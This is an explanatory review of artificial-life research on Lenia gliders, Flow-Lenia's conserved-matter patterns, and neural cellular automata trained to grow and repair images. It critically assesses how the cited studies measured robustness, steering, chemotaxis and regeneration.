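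All three groups survived partial updates, in which cells skip steps at random, so this ability evidently doesn't depend on the search. It also addresses the concern that Life-like systems depend on all cells updating at the same time.

The usual pattern formed 94% of the time even with noise of standard deviation 4.5 in the starting state. Cell values run from 0 to 1, so noise this strong leaves little of the trained square. Hamon and colleagues conclude that the finished pattern is a strong attractor, meaning a state that many different starting states lead to. The 0.79 for random search is consistent with this, because those patterns originally grew from random squares.

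Not all starting shapes work. A hand-drawn disk of the right size, shaded from one side to the other, turned into the usual pattern, and a very large disk broke up into several. Smaller disks and evenly shaded ones died easily. This is partly because gliders must be asymmetric, and Lenia's rule keeps a symmetric disk symmetric, apart from small grid and rounding errors.

The last row is relevant to Davis's finding that many gliders depend on the simulation's resolution. Shrinking the kernels to 15% of their original size cut their radius from between 15 and 40 cells to about two to six, and the trained patterns mostly still held together. The team did not vary the time step in the same way, so the patterns might still fail at very fine steps.

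These are averages over ten patterns. Most of the patterns probably come from a single run, the only one whose best pattern averaged more than 1.8 cells per step among obstacles.

### How a pattern turns

When a trained pattern hits an obstacle, it usually changes direction and regains its shape. To find out why, the researchers paused a simulation with no obstacles, erased part of a pattern by hand, then resumed it. The pattern regrew and moved off in a new direction. Losing cells is therefore enough to make a pattern turn, and an obstacle works by removing cells. When part of one side is missing, the weighted sums around the gap change, growth shifts to other places, and the pattern re-forms facing a different direction.

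Hamon and colleagues describe this, in quotation marks, as a collective "decision" by the pattern's cells. They class it as morphological computation, in which a body's shape performs a task one might expect of a controller. The mechanism is real and needs no central part, but "decision" suggests that something weighs alternatives, whereas here the damage and the rule together determine the new heading. The evidence for regrowth consists of films, with no count of how often the original shape came back.

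Copies of a pattern placed in the same grid interacted in ways they had not been trained to. Some pairs collided and stayed separate. The team guesses that a rule trained to prevent excessive growth also prevents growth where two patterns crowd each other. Chan similarly suggested that some kernels act as a repelling force. Other pairs travelled side by side, parted briefly at an obstacle and rejoined. Sometimes a collision produced a third pattern, apparently when one of the two had just hit a wall and was still regrowing.

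### Making a pattern follow a cue

The team also wanted to steer a finished pattern without altering its rule. They added a third type of cell as a cue, and one extra rule for how the cue affects the pattern's growth. They generated many candidates for this extra rule at random. For each one, the program moved a disk of cue cells along a straight line near a moving pattern and kept the rule if the pattern overlapped the disk at the end. A person then tested the remaining rules by dragging the cue around in a live simulation, and picked those that drew the pattern along without disturbing it too much.

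This worked well enough for the experimenter to lead a pattern around the grid. The pattern could still survive collisions with obstacles and other patterns, and it went back to its normal behaviour once the cue was gone. But the extra rule upsets the balance between growth and decay, and some patterns died, exploded or split off a copy. The team had tuned the rule to a single pattern. On others it sometimes worked and sometimes destroyed them. The paper gives no success rate, and its examples come from the patterns where the rule worked.

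This is weak evidence of goal-seeking. The experiment doesn't include the obvious test of pursuit, which is whether a pattern that loses the cue behind a wall finds another way to it. The pattern also didn't have to change to follow the cue, because the attraction comes from the added rule, which two rounds of selection had picked because it produces following. Chan's snakes, which turn towards nearby food dots, are better evidence in one respect, since Chan was not selecting for that behaviour in particular.

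### What the survival score leaves out

The obstacle test checks a pattern's size, steadiness and connectedness at the end of a run, but not its movement. The team tested movement only on an empty grid and otherwise measured speed separately. A pattern that came to rest against an obstacle would pass, as would one that turned into a different compact pattern of similar size. A pattern that divided into two healthy, well-separated copies would fail. *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space* (2026) lists how to define a soliton, and how to detect one automatically, among the open questions about Lenia.

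Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, used a stricter measure on four of Chan's gliders, including Orbium. They sorted a glider's cell values from brightest to darkest in 5,400 snapshots of the undisturbed glider and measured how far the sorted list normally strays from its typical form. After a disturbance, the glider counts as recovered only if its list returns to that range. Explosion and change into another pattern count as failures. The measure ignores where the bright and dark cells are, but it distinguishes recovery from mere survival.

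Cool and colleagues tested a milder disturbance than an obstacle. They blanked out regions of the grid, so that the kernels skipped those cells and gave the remaining ones more weight. A blanked region doesn't erase anything, but it affects a glider as soon as a kernel reaches it, before the glider arrives. They started each of four gliders in 360 directions in each of ten layouts. Three tended to turn away from the blanked regions or slide along their edges, and the fourth usually died. Orbium, which the Inria team's obstacles had killed, survived longest. Cool and colleagues call the turning "agnosiophobia", fear of the unknown, although they trace it to the way each glider recovers its shape.

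In tests that placed a permanent blank patch of three by three cells at each point of a glider, one point at a time, a patch on the right side made the glider turn left, and a patch on the left side made it turn right. The positions that caused the sharpest turns were next to those that killed the glider, and large turns came only with long recoveries in which the glider was badly deformed. One of the four gliders never died, but some patches along its midline made it explode or change into another pattern, and a survival score could count either outcome as success.

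In all these recoveries the pattern regains its shape but not its heading. This follows from Lenia's rule, which weighs all directions equally, is the same everywhere, and computes the next state only from the present one. Once a deflected glider has regained its shape, the grid holds the same glider pointing another way, with no trace of its earlier heading. Its state could bring it back on course only while it is still deformed.

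The same is true of the patterns from the curriculum search, even though the search trained them to reach a position. The search used the target only for scoring and never placed it in the grid. Its only effects on the finished pattern are speed, some resistance to obstacles, and the initial direction set by the starting square. Like Life's glider, these patterns don't correct their heading after a collision, but they regain their shape after far more damage than the glider does.

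In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing course correction from outside, using a neural network of about 800,000 parameters. The network takes the Lenia grid as input and steers a glider by brightening or dimming small discs of cells, and its training penalized each intervention. Over 200 steps, the glider's movement matched the requested direction with an average score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is a right angle. The score was the same for gliders new to the network, but fell to 0.81 for new directions and 0.76 when both were new. The network learned to give a short push and then leave the glider alone, which works because a glider keeps its new heading.

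When a person chose the directions, the network could guide a glider through a maze. The target here is in the network and the person, and they steer the glider. Some gliders still disintegrated or exploded when they hit a wall, and the network could seldom rescue a badly deformed one. Flow-Lenia conserves matter, so its patterns can't vanish in this way. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) says this makes its obstacle results hard to compare with those of Hamon and colleagues.

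## Flow-Lenia: conserved matter, food and movement up a gradient

A Lenia pattern can die because nothing prevents all its cells from fading together. Flow-Lenia removes that possibility by treating a cell's value as an amount of matter. Matter can move between cells but never appears or disappears, so the total on the grid stays constant. Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, an Inria team that again included Chan, introduced the system in a 2023 conference paper and extended it in a 2025 journal article, both with the main title *Flow-Lenia*.

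The model by Guillet and Jülicher also limits growth, but its whole grid shares one stock, so growth in one place can use what decay released far away. In Flow-Lenia, a cell can gain only the matter that nearby cells lose.

### From growth to flow

Flow-Lenia calculates the growth value, here written U, exactly as Lenia does. Lenia adds a small part of U to the cell. Flow-Lenia instead reads U as an affinity map, which measures how strongly each place attracts matter, and moves the matter with a velocity, or flow, of

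F = (1 − α)∇U − α∇A

where A is the amount of matter in a cell, summed over all channels. The symbol ∇ stands for slope, so ∇U is an arrow that points in the direction in which affinity rises fastest. The term (1 − α)∇U carries matter uphill on the affinity map, and the term −α∇A carries it away from crowded cells. The factor α sets the balance between them:

α = (A/β)^n, clipped to the range 0 to 1

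Here β is a critical amount of matter, and the team set n to 2. In a cell that holds half the critical amount, α is 0.25, so affinity gets three-quarters of the weight. At 90% of the critical amount, α is 0.81, and crowding mostly determines where matter goes. At or above the critical amount, matter only spreads out. The crowding term replaces Lenia's upper clip. Without it, all the matter could pile into a few cells.

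Affinity moves matter only where it differs from place to place. In Lenia, a growth value of −1 lowers a cell's value. In Flow-Lenia, if the affinity U is −1 throughout a region, it has no slope there and the matter only diffuses. With a single kernel and Orbium's growth function, affinity peaks where the surroundings are 15% full, so matter drifts towards those places from areas that are too crowded or too empty.

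The program estimates the affinity map's slope at each cell from adjacent cells, so matter can settle on a low peak even when a higher one is nearby. The peaks also move, because they depend on where the matter is. A pattern can travel if the arrangement of its matter keeps moving a peak ahead as the matter climbs towards it.

### One transport step

Flow-Lenia takes its transport method from Moroz's *Reintegration tracking*, a 2020 blog post on simulating fluids. Some earlier programs kept one particle per cell and merged particles that landed in the same cell, so the number of particles fell as the simulation ran. Moroz instead treats the contents of each cell as a box of evenly spread matter. The program shifts each box along the flow, and each cell collects the parts of the boxes that land on it.

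The team's settings were a time step of dt = 0.2 and a box 1.3 cells wide. In one dimension, take a cell that runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and holds one unit of matter, with a flow of 1 to the right:

1. The centre of the box moves by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
2. The box now runs from 0.2 − 0.65 = −0.45 to 0.2 + 0.65 = 0.85.
3. The stretch from −0.45 to 0.5 still lies in the original cell. It is 0.95 long, and 0.95/1.3 is about 73% of the matter.
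4. The stretch from 0.5 to 0.85 lies in the right-hand neighbour. It is 0.35 long, about 27% of the matter.

The two shares add up to the whole box, and the same holds for any flow, so no matter is lost.

Since the box is wider than a cell, some matter leaks out even when the flow is zero: about 77% stays and 11.5% goes to each side. The team calls the half-width of the box a temperature, by analogy with the random jostling of particles. As they raised it, the patterns passed through different regimes, and the liveliest ones appeared near the border between regular texture and a state where everything evens out.

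### Random rules in both systems

The team drew 105 sets of rule parameters at random and ran each set in both Lenia and Flow-Lenia, starting from a 40-by-40 square of random values. After 150 steps, most of the Lenia grids were empty or full, while most of the Flow-Lenia grids held localized patterns. The paper shows these results in pictures and gives no count.

The comparison alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because at the team's temperature, matter that only diffused would spread about six cells along each axis in 150 steps, so even a structureless 40-cell patch would still look bounded at the end. Better evidence comes from the patterns the team found by browsing random rules. Some spun, some writhed like snakes, and in one family dots kept dividing and merging. One pattern with a membrane and a nucleus moved unpredictably until it abruptly changed form. With two channels, the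 team found patterns of one recognisable kind whose features varied with the amount of matter they held. Many others stood still or moved slowly.

In Lenia, much of the search effort goes into avoiding rules under which everything dies or explodes. Flow-Lenia prevents both outcomes in advance, so the search can look for particular behaviour.

### Four evolved behaviours

The team evolved patterns for four tasks, scoring each pattern largely by its centre of mass, the average position of its matter.

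| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Directed motion | Distance between the centre of mass at step 0 and at step 400 |
| Turning | Distance covered in steps 0–200, plus distance covered in steps 200–400, plus the angle between the two legs |
| Passing obstacles | As for directed motion, with walls in the way |
| Chemotaxis | Average concentration of a chemical where the matter is at step 500 |

A design consisted of the rule parameters and the starting square. The team optimised it with OpenES, an evolution strategy that makes slightly altered copies of the current design, runs each one, and shifts the design towards the alterations that scored well. They used 16 designs per generation and set the size of each shift with Adam, a standard method, at a learning rate of 0.01. Unlike the earlier Inria search for Lenia patterns, this search needed neither gradient descent through the simulation nor a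 curriculum of gradually harder targets.

For directed motion, rules with two channels did well, and rules with 20 kernels reached good solutions sooner than rules with 10. The best pattern moves because its two channels attract and repel each other. Single-channel patterns did poorly at first but reached similar speeds when the optimiser ran much longer, for example for 5,000 generations.

The team also ran the same procedure on the original Lenia. The optimisation was unstable, and every pattern it produced exploded. The score is partly responsible, because an explosion that spreads unevenly also shifts the centre of mass, and the score doesn't penalise it. The Lenia search by Hamon and colleagues penalised explosions by comparing each result with a small disk, and it found fast, compact patterns. Lenia can therefore be optimised with a suitable score, but in Flow-Lenia even a very simple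 score can produce localized patterns.

In the turning task, a pattern scores highest by moving fast in one direction, reversing, and moving fast back. The turning angle counts as zero if either leg is too short, because otherwise a pattern could score well by wobbling on the spot. The best pattern travels in straight lines and makes a 180° turn at regular intervals. Its internal dynamics produce the turns without any outside trigger.

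For the obstacle task, the team placed walls at random points on a circle around the starting square and moved them for each evaluation. Five of the 25 kernels read the wall channel, so a pattern could respond to a wall before touching it. The walls push matter away with a strong flow. The best pattern deforms against them, holds together and gets out of the ring.

The team gives conservation of matter as a reason for caution in comparing this with the Lenia results, and a difference in the walls also makes the comparison harder. In the Lenia experiments, a wall emptied the cells it touched, so a collision removed part of the pattern, whereas a Flow-Lenia wall displaces matter without destroying any.

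### Climbing by law and climbing by selection

Chemotaxis is movement along a chemical gradient, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar. To test for it, the team added a channel Γ holding a fixed "chemical", whose concentration falls off in a bell curve around a source. They placed the source at a random point on a circle around the starting square, so that the distance stayed the same but the direction changed from one evaluation to the next. A pattern that always headed the same way would therefore do badly. Five extra kernels let the chemical influence affinity, and the optimiser tuned those as well. The score was

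f = Σ(A × Γ) / ΣA

with both sums over the whole grid at step 500. Because total matter is constant, a pattern can raise this score only by moving its matter to where the chemical is concentrated. The best patterns climbed all the way to the source.

Matter moves up the affinity gradient under every Flow-Lenia rule, including rules drawn at random, because the flow equation makes it do so. The equation doesn't refer to the chemical, so a whole pattern moves up the chemical gradient only if its rule connects affinity to the chemical in the right way. The optimiser had to search for such a rule.

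However, the optimiser may have needed to find only a simple solution. A growth function rises as its input increases from zero to μ. If μ for one of the chemical kernels is at or above the highest concentration the kernel measures, that kernel's contribution to affinity rises all the way to the source. All matter on the slope is then pulled towards the source, whether or not it belongs to an organised pattern, much as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

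An easy way to test whether a pattern's organisation helps it climb the gradient is to scatter its matter into a shapeless cloud and run the cloud under the evolved rule. If the cloud reached the source just as well, the organisation would contribute nothing. One could also put a wall across the direct route, since matter that only follows the local slope would press against it. The team reported neither test.

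Even so, this goes beyond what the Lenia gliders do, because they cannot recover a lost heading. In Flow-Lenia, the source of the gradient stays in the grid, so a pattern knocked off course can still end up in the same place.

### What survival means when matter cannot vanish

The robustness test for Lenia patterns limited a pattern's total matter and how much that total could change. Flow-Lenia conserves matter, so a pattern is almost certain to stay within both limits. A random 40-by-40 starting square holds about 800 units of matter, and the total will still be about 800 after any collision. The only other requirement is that the pattern stay in one piece, and a pattern that spread thinly and evenly over the whole grid might meet that too.

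Robustness in Flow-Lenia comes only partly from the conservation law, which ensures that matter survives. Whether the matter returns to the same shape and keeps moving as before depends on the rule and the pattern, and a survival score barely measures this. The shape-recovery measure that Cool and colleagues applied to four Lenia gliders would be far more informative, but the *Flow-Lenia* papers don't include it or anything similar. They also don't report the share of obstacle courses completed, so there is no figure to compare with the 0.95 threshold for Lenia.

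### Adding decay and food

One variant of Flow-Lenia drops strict conservation. Matter decays at a fixed rate, and a separate map holds the food. Where matter and food occupy the same cell, food turns into matter in proportion to the matter present, up to the amount of food available. For example, with a digestion rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.01, a cell with one unit of matter and plenty of food gains 0.1 and loses 0.01 in a step. If only 0.04 units of food remain, it gains 0.04 instead of 0.1, and with no food it shrinks by 1% per step. Patterns can sense food through kernels that read the food map.

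Survival is informative again in this variant, because a pattern that doesn't eat fades away. With random parameters and no training, some patterns moved to nearby food and consumed it. Some that grew after eating divided into two identical patterns. Others changed shape when their matter fell below a certain level, and a few that had been motionless began to forage. On the project's website, Plantec and colleagues describe a motionless pattern that, as it decays, grows "a sort of 'mouth'" and heads for food, which they see as a kind of adaptive behaviour.

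It is not very surprising that untrained patterns approach food, since attraction to food may be common among random rules and decay would remove many of the patterns that lack it. In the long runs described below, a piece of food is a square of 5 by 5 cells, which adds only about 0.02 to the average over a kernel with a radius of 20 cells. The random search drew μ from between 0.05 and 0.5. If the food kernels came from the same range, most of them would be on the rising side of their growth function, so those with a positive weight would attract matter to food and those with a negative weight would repel it.

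The change from resting to foraging is more interesting, because the pattern's behaviour depends on its own condition. A shape that is stable with a lot of matter may be unstable with less, and the shape it changes into may happen to move. That would be enough to look like hunger. We don't know how often this happens, because the evidence is a handful of videos. Patterns that stay still until they starve also disappear, so observers are more likely to notice the ones that move.

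### Rules that travel with the matter

Lenia species that need different rules cannot share a grid, but in Flow-Lenia they can to some extent, because moving matter can carry numbers with it. The matter in each cell carries a list of weights that set how much each kernel counts towards affinity there, so matter with different weights behaves differently on the same grid. All cells still use the same kernels and growth functions, because fast methods for computing the averages require the same kernel everywhere.

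Flint cautions about searches that change the rule until a sturdy pattern appears. Making the weights part of the grid's state partly addresses this, because different patterns then arise and compete under the same rules, with the kernels and growth functions fixed for the whole run.

When matter with different lists of weights arrives in one cell, the preferred rule in Flow-Lenia picks one list at random instead of averaging them. A list that arrives with more matter has better odds. If 0.6 units arrive with one list and 0.2 with another, and nothing else arrives, the odds are about 60 to 40. All the matter in the cell then takes on the chosen list. A pattern can therefore convert a neighbour's matter to its own weights, which is the only way to grow when there is no food.

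In the 2023 paper, the team started 144 patches with different weights on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid and ran the simulation for 200,000 steps, with random mutations every 500 steps. Some lists of weights spread over large parts of the grid before the simulation stabilized. In places, matter with one list formed a membrane around a nucleus with another, which the team compares to symbiosis.

### Half a million steps

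The 2025 article followed this kind of competition for 500,000 steps, with five random seeds per setting. Each run had three channels and 45 kernels. Mutations came as "beams" that added the same random change to the weights of every cell in a random 10-by-10 patch, because a mutation in a single cell would soon have lost out to its neighbours.

The team compared three worlds. The plain one started with 64 patches and had no decay. The "dissipative" one also removed matter at random places and added new random patches in one corner of the grid. The food world had decay and started with 32 pieces of food, with more appearing at random. The team counted every distinct list of weights as a species, however small the difference.

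The number of species rose quickly and then levelled off at every mutation rate. A higher mutation rate gave more species, but less than proportionally more. The team takes this as a sign of competition, because they would otherwise expect the number to rise in proportion to the mutation rate. They also plotted the weights over time and saw branching trees, which they read as clear evidence that some weights are fitter than others.

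Both results would also appear if no species had any advantage. A grid of fixed size has room for a limited number of species, and some die out in the lottery by luck alone. With more mutations, more new species compete for the same space, so the number of species rises less than proportionally. The survivors form a tree whenever descendants inherit weights and some lineages die out. The results show that species displace one another, but showing that better ones win would require a control in which the weights have no effect on how matter moves.

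To measure evolution more directly, the team used two scores of "evolutionary activity". At each step, the count-based score for a species increases by the amount of matter it holds. The non-neutral score increases only when the species' share of the matter grows, so a long stalemate adds nothing. Both scores fell as mutations became more frequent. In the fitted curves, a fourfold rise in the mutation rate roughly halved the non-neutral score and cut the count-based score to about 37% of its earlier value. A species loses its accumulated score when it goes extinct, and frequent mutation shortens the life of every species.

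The team had expected food and dissipation to stimulate evolution, as theories about the origin of life suggest. The food world and the dissipative world both scored significantly higher than the plain one, but the scores count matter, and the worlds contained different amounts of it. When the team divided by total matter, the plain world scored highest on average, the food world caught up only towards the end, and the dissipative world was far behind. The team acknowledges that its definition of a species is too fine and suggests that clusters of similar weights would be a better unit.

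These runs could produce patterns that seek food without an experimenter having selected for it, which would avoid the main weakness of the chemotaxis result. But nobody made the measurement most useful for studying agency, which is whether patterns at the end of a run found food faster or recovered better from damage than those at the start.

### Searching for whole worlds

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, first posted in May 2025, describes a search for whole grids rather than single patterns. The "AI scientist" is the same kind of goal-exploration program that found the robust Lenia patterns, but without gradient descent. Its targets are measurements of the whole grid, including evolutionary activity, the size of the compressed video (a stand-in for complexity) and how unevenly matter is spread at several scales.

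When each measurement was divided into five bands, the search reached 576 combinations and random sampling reached 205. In some of the worlds it found, larger patterns appear to consume smaller ones. In a second experiment, all the matter started in one corner of a grid with walls and passages, and the search aimed to move the matter's centre of mass to different final positions. The search moved matter further than random sampling did, in some cases because a large pattern broke into small, fast pieces that could get through narrow corridors. The score tracks matter instead of individuals, so a broken pattern counts as a success.

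The researchers also found that a single mutation or a small change in the starting grid can substantially alter how a Flow-Lenia world develops. Individual patterns may still recover their shape, but conserving matter does not generally guarantee stable behaviour.

### A simpler conserving rule

Flow-Lenia's transport method conserves matter only while flows are moderate. The 2025 implementation collects matter only from cells less than five away, so with dt = 0.2 matter would start to escape at a flow of about 19. *MaCE* (Papadopoulos and Guichard, 2025) proposes a rule without this weakness, "mass-conserving evolution", which can turn almost any cellular automaton into one that conserves mass.

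Each cell divides its matter among the nine cells of its three-by-three block, itself included, in proportion to exp(b·U), where U is the affinity of the receiving cell and the constant b sets how strongly affinity counts. In one dimension, if a cell and its left neighbour have an affinity of 0, the right neighbour has 0.1, and b = 8, the weights are 1, 1 and e^0.8 ≈ 2.23. The right neighbour therefore receives 53% of the matter, and the other two cells split the rest equally. The shares always add up to 1, so the rule conserves matter. With b = 0, matter only diffuses.

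The rule also has a definite continuous limit, which Flow-Lenia may lack:

∂A/∂t = ∇²A − 2b∇·(A∇U)

The term ∇²A is ordinary diffusion, and the other term carries matter up the affinity slope. The equation has the same form as the Keller–Segel model, which biologists use for bacteria that individually drift towards a chemical. The matter itself therefore climbs the slope before any pattern forms. Even if the equation has a limit, particular gliders may not survive in it, as Lenia has shown.

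Papadopoulos and Guichard applied the rule to Lenia, ran 100 random parameter settings for 1,000 steps each and judged by eye whether moving patterns appeared. About 83% of runs produced moving patterns, but they had chosen a sampling method that already worked well in Lenia. The figure was 61% when they drew the parameters independently. With conservation, a single rule often supported dozens of different moving patterns, whereas a standard Lenia rule usually supports one, rarely two or three. In this respect the conserving version is closer to the Game of Life, where all patterns share one rule.

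Decay and food produced much the same behaviour as in Flow-Lenia. One motionless pattern lost matter until it expelled its nucleus, then began to move, spread and reproduce, and sometimes froze again after eating. The two systems have different transport rules but both show this cycle, which suggests that it follows more from conserved matter and affinity than from the details of either system.

In automata with whole-number states, Papadopoulos and Guichard let each cell pass its matter to the neighbour with the highest affinity. Many kinds of gliders appeared. When gliders met, some bounced, some combined and some were destroyed, but the total amount of matter stayed the same.

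Papadopoulos and Guichard also applied the rule to a neural cellular automaton, taking the affinity from its network's output. They trained it to grow a picture of a lizard from one cell that held all the colour needed for the finished picture. The matter in the cell first turned green, then spread outwards and separated into different colours. By step 96 it had formed the complete lizard, with none left over.

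## Training neural cellular automata to regrow a damaged shape

Papadopoulos and Guichard grew their lizard from one cell by following a method from *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020), an interactive article in the online journal *Distill*. Mordvintsev and colleagues wanted to know how cells can build a body from a single egg, stop at the right point and, in animals such as salamanders, replace a lost limb. Lenia researchers usually look for rules and then see which patterns survive under them, but Mordvintsev and colleagues started with an ordinary picture and trained a rule to grow it.

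### One step of the learned rule

Each cell holds 16 numbers, called channels. Four of them give the red, green, blue and opacity of one pixel, and training compares only these four with the target picture. The other 12 are hidden channels, which have no preset meaning. Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, describe the update in detail. In the original version it works like this:

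1. Three fixed filters read the cell and its eight neighbours. One copies the cell's own value. The other two, the Sobel filters, estimate how steeply the value changes from left to right and from top to bottom. Three filters on 16 channels give 48 numbers.
2. A small neural network, the same for every cell, takes the 48 numbers. Its 128 hidden units each compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with zero. Sixteen output units then combine those results into one proposed change per channel.
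3. With probability one half, the cell adds the proposed changes to its channels. Otherwise it skips the update and keeps its old values.
4. A mask sets all 16 channels to zero in every cell that is not living. A cell counts as living if its own opacity or a neighbour's is above 0.1, and it has to meet this condition both before and after the update.

The network is tiny, with 8,336 parameters if every unit has a bias term. The hidden layer has 128 × (48 + 1) = 6,272 of them and the output layer has 16 × (128 + 1) = 2,064. A target picture of 40 by 40 pixels contains 6,400 values, fewer than the network has parameters.

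The mask makes a shape grow from its edge. An empty cell next to a visible one counts as living, so it can raise its own opacity. Once its opacity passes 0.1, the next ring of cells counts as living too. The shape can spread by at most one cell per step, so a picture 40 cells wide needs about 20 steps to grow from its centre, even if no cell skips an update. The lizard that Masumori and colleagues trained took about 50. If no cell has an opacity above 0.1, the mask sets the whole grid to zero and it stays there, so death is permanent.

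An NCA cell reads only nine cells, far fewer than a typical Lenia kernel covers, so information has to cross the shape in many small steps. The Sobel filters also give every cell the same fixed up and left directions, so an NCA lizard regrows upright, whereas a Lenia glider can recover facing a new way.

### Growing a shape from one cell

Training starts from a seed, a single living cell in an empty grid. The program runs the rule for a random number of steps between 64 and 96. It then computes the average squared difference between the four visible channels and the target, and backpropagates through all the steps to adjust the network's weights. The seed stays the same throughout training, unlike the starting square in the Lenia search, so the picture has to come from the rule.

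This procedure checks the picture only between steps 64 and 96. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that after step 96, some shapes exploded, some decayed, and others happened to stay almost stable or even regrow parts.

Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, used the 2020 design to train ten models, five on a picture of a flower and five on a heart. At step 96 all ten matched their pictures, with a median squared error below 0.0001. By step 4,096, eight of the ten no longer matched, and the median squared error was 0.26 for the flower and 0.34 for the heart. An error of 0.26 is equivalent to every value being off by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

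### Keeping the shape with a pool of earlier states

To make a shape last, the training has to include what happens after it is complete. Running the rule for thousands of steps in every round would take too much memory, because the gradient needs a record of each step. Mordvintsev and colleagues used a sample pool instead, a store of 1,024 grids that begin as copies of the seed. Each training round has four steps:

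1. The program draws a batch of eight grids at random from the pool.
2. It replaces the grid that is furthest from the target with a fresh seed.
3. It runs all eight for 64 to 96 steps and adjusts the rule.
4. It puts the eight results back in the pool.

A finished flower drawn from the pool must still be a flower 64 to 96 steps later. The fresh seed keeps the rule able to grow the shape from scratch. Zuo and colleagues trained for 8,000 rounds, enough to draw each place in the pool about 62 times. A grid that is never the worst in its batch could therefore accumulate about 5,000 steps, although the gradient runs through at most 96 of them at a time.

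All ten models that Zuo and colleagues trained with a pool of grids still showed their picture after 4,096 steps. This is strong evidence that the pool works, but some grids in it may have already run for nearly that many steps during training, so the test may not go far beyond what the models were trained on.

### What random skipping does

Living tissue has no global clock to keep its cells in step, and skipping half the updates at random removes the need for one. Zuo and colleagues trained models with and without skipped updates, using a pool and a fixed learning rate. All ten models that skipped updates during training could draw their picture at step 96, but only three of the ten that updated every cell at every step could. Six of the seven failures ended as empty grids, from which the rule cannot recover.

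The advantage of letting cells skip updates during training depends on the training settings. Zuo and colleagues retrained two of the failed flower models without skipping at two lower learning rates, and all four runs succeeded. The ten models trained with skipping still kept their picture for 4,096 steps when every cell updated at every step. The Lenia patterns that Hamon and colleagues tested also survived a change in how often cells update.

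Random skipping does not make every rule more stable. If a single cell's update multiplies its value by −1.5, then without skipping the value alternates in sign and grows without limit. If the cell randomly skips half its updates, the average over many runs is multiplied by (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25 at each step and quickly approaches zero. But in any single run the magnitude of the value stays the same or grows at each step, and the average shrinks only because positive and negative runs cancel. Zuo and colleagues derived an exact condition for when a grid of such linear cells settles. That condition doesn't explain the failures in training, because a trained NCA is not linear.

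### Erasing parts during training

Training with a pool of grids teaches the rule to keep a shape whole. To teach the rule to repair damage as well, Mordvintsev and colleagues erased parts of some grids from the pool before running them. In their version, Zuo and colleagues erased a circular patch from half of each batch. The program still compared the result with the complete picture, so the rule could reduce its error only by filling the hole within 64 to 96 steps.

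Zuo and colleagues then compared all three kinds of training on the same wound. They erased a circular patch at step 96, let the rule run for 80 more steps and calculated

recovery = 100 × (error just after damage − final error) / (error just after damage − error before damage)

If the error is 0.001 before the damage, 0.101 just after it and 0.016 at the end, the recovery is 85%. A recovery of 0% means no improvement, and a negative recovery means that the error kept growing.

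They also tested much smaller disturbances by adding random noise of about 0.001 to the living cells and comparing the grid with an undisturbed copy 64 steps later. The last column of the table shows how the size of the difference changed, where 1 means no change.

| Training | Off target after 4,096 steps | Recovery, flower | Recovery, heart | Tiny disturbance after 64 steps (flower, heart) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
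| From the seed only | 8 of 10 | −46% | −46% | 3.0, 4.4 |
| With a pool | 0 of 10 | −7% | +4% | 0.2, 0.1 |
| With a pool and damage | 0 of 10 | +85% | +99% | 0.6, 1.1 |

The negative scores in the top row probably overstate the harm from the wound, because most of these models drift away from their picture even without one, and the score counts that drift as a failure to heal. The models also seem to have varied widely, since the confidence interval for the difference between the top and bottom rows includes zero for the heart.

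More surprisingly, models trained with a pool but no damage reduced tiny disturbances to a tenth or a fifth of their size (last column), yet they did not heal a wound. Models trained with damage healed the wound but left tiny disturbances at roughly their original size. Resistance to small errors therefore does not predict repair of large ones. Hamon and colleagues saw something similar in Lenia, where training among obstacles did not make patterns tolerate noise. Damage training also slightly reduces accuracy. At step 96 the median error was about four times as high for the flower and nine times as high for the heart as with a pool alone, though still far too small to matter for the picture.

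A grid can regrow the right picture without returning to its earlier state. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, trained three models of the lizard with a pool and damage, but without random skipping. Every damaged lizard they tested returned to the right shape, but the finished lizards' channels kept oscillating by tiny amounts. After a large wound, some lizards settled into a different cycle from the one before the damage. Training could not have prevented this, because it compares only the four visible channels with the target and leaves the hidden channels free.

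### Regrowth without damage training

Mordvintsev and colleagues noted that models trained with only a pool "often develop some regenerative capabilities". This is probably because the pool contains imperfect shapes, especially early in training, and a rule that learns to correct them can also repair some damage.

Estimates of this ability depend on who measures it and how. In the table above, the models trained with only a pool recovered −7% and +4% on average, which is effectively nothing. These averages may combine models that healed with models that got worse, and 80 steps may be too short for a slow recovery. Mordvintsev and colleagues reported no numbers and invited readers to erase parts of the picture in the article. They wrote that damage training made regrowth much stronger, especially in the central area.

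A newer system with much sharper output showed the same weakness at the centre. NCAs are hard to scale up because training memory grows with the number of cells and signals need more steps to cross a larger grid. In *A New Kind of Network?*, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) measured 14.3 gigabytes of training memory for a single picture of 256 by 256 cells, and a grid of 512 by 512 did not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

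Pajouheshgar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Cellular Automata*, avoid this problem by keeping the grid small. Their NCA has 96 by 96 cells with 32 channels each and a rule of about 41,000 parameters. A second network of about 11,000 parameters turns the cell states into a picture of 768 by 768 pixels, so each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels. Growth and repair take place only on the coarse grid.

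They trained the system for 20,000 rounds with a pool and random skipping, but without damage. The paper shows a picture regrowing after severe damage and describes this as a return to the same attractor, but gives no recovery score or success rate. The system's online demo, *cells2pixels*, lets visitors erase parts of the picture, and several did so when its creator presented it on the forum Hacker News. esychology, in *High-Res Neural Cellular Automata*, confirmed there that the model had never met damage in training, and described its regrowth as emergent but "somewhat brittle", particularly when the centre is missing. One user destroyed a picture of a kitten with five horizontal eraser strokes. Another found that the picture usually collapsed after losing a large part of its centre but usually regrew after losing parts around it. A third saw it regrow after damage to its centre, with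 a slightly different result.

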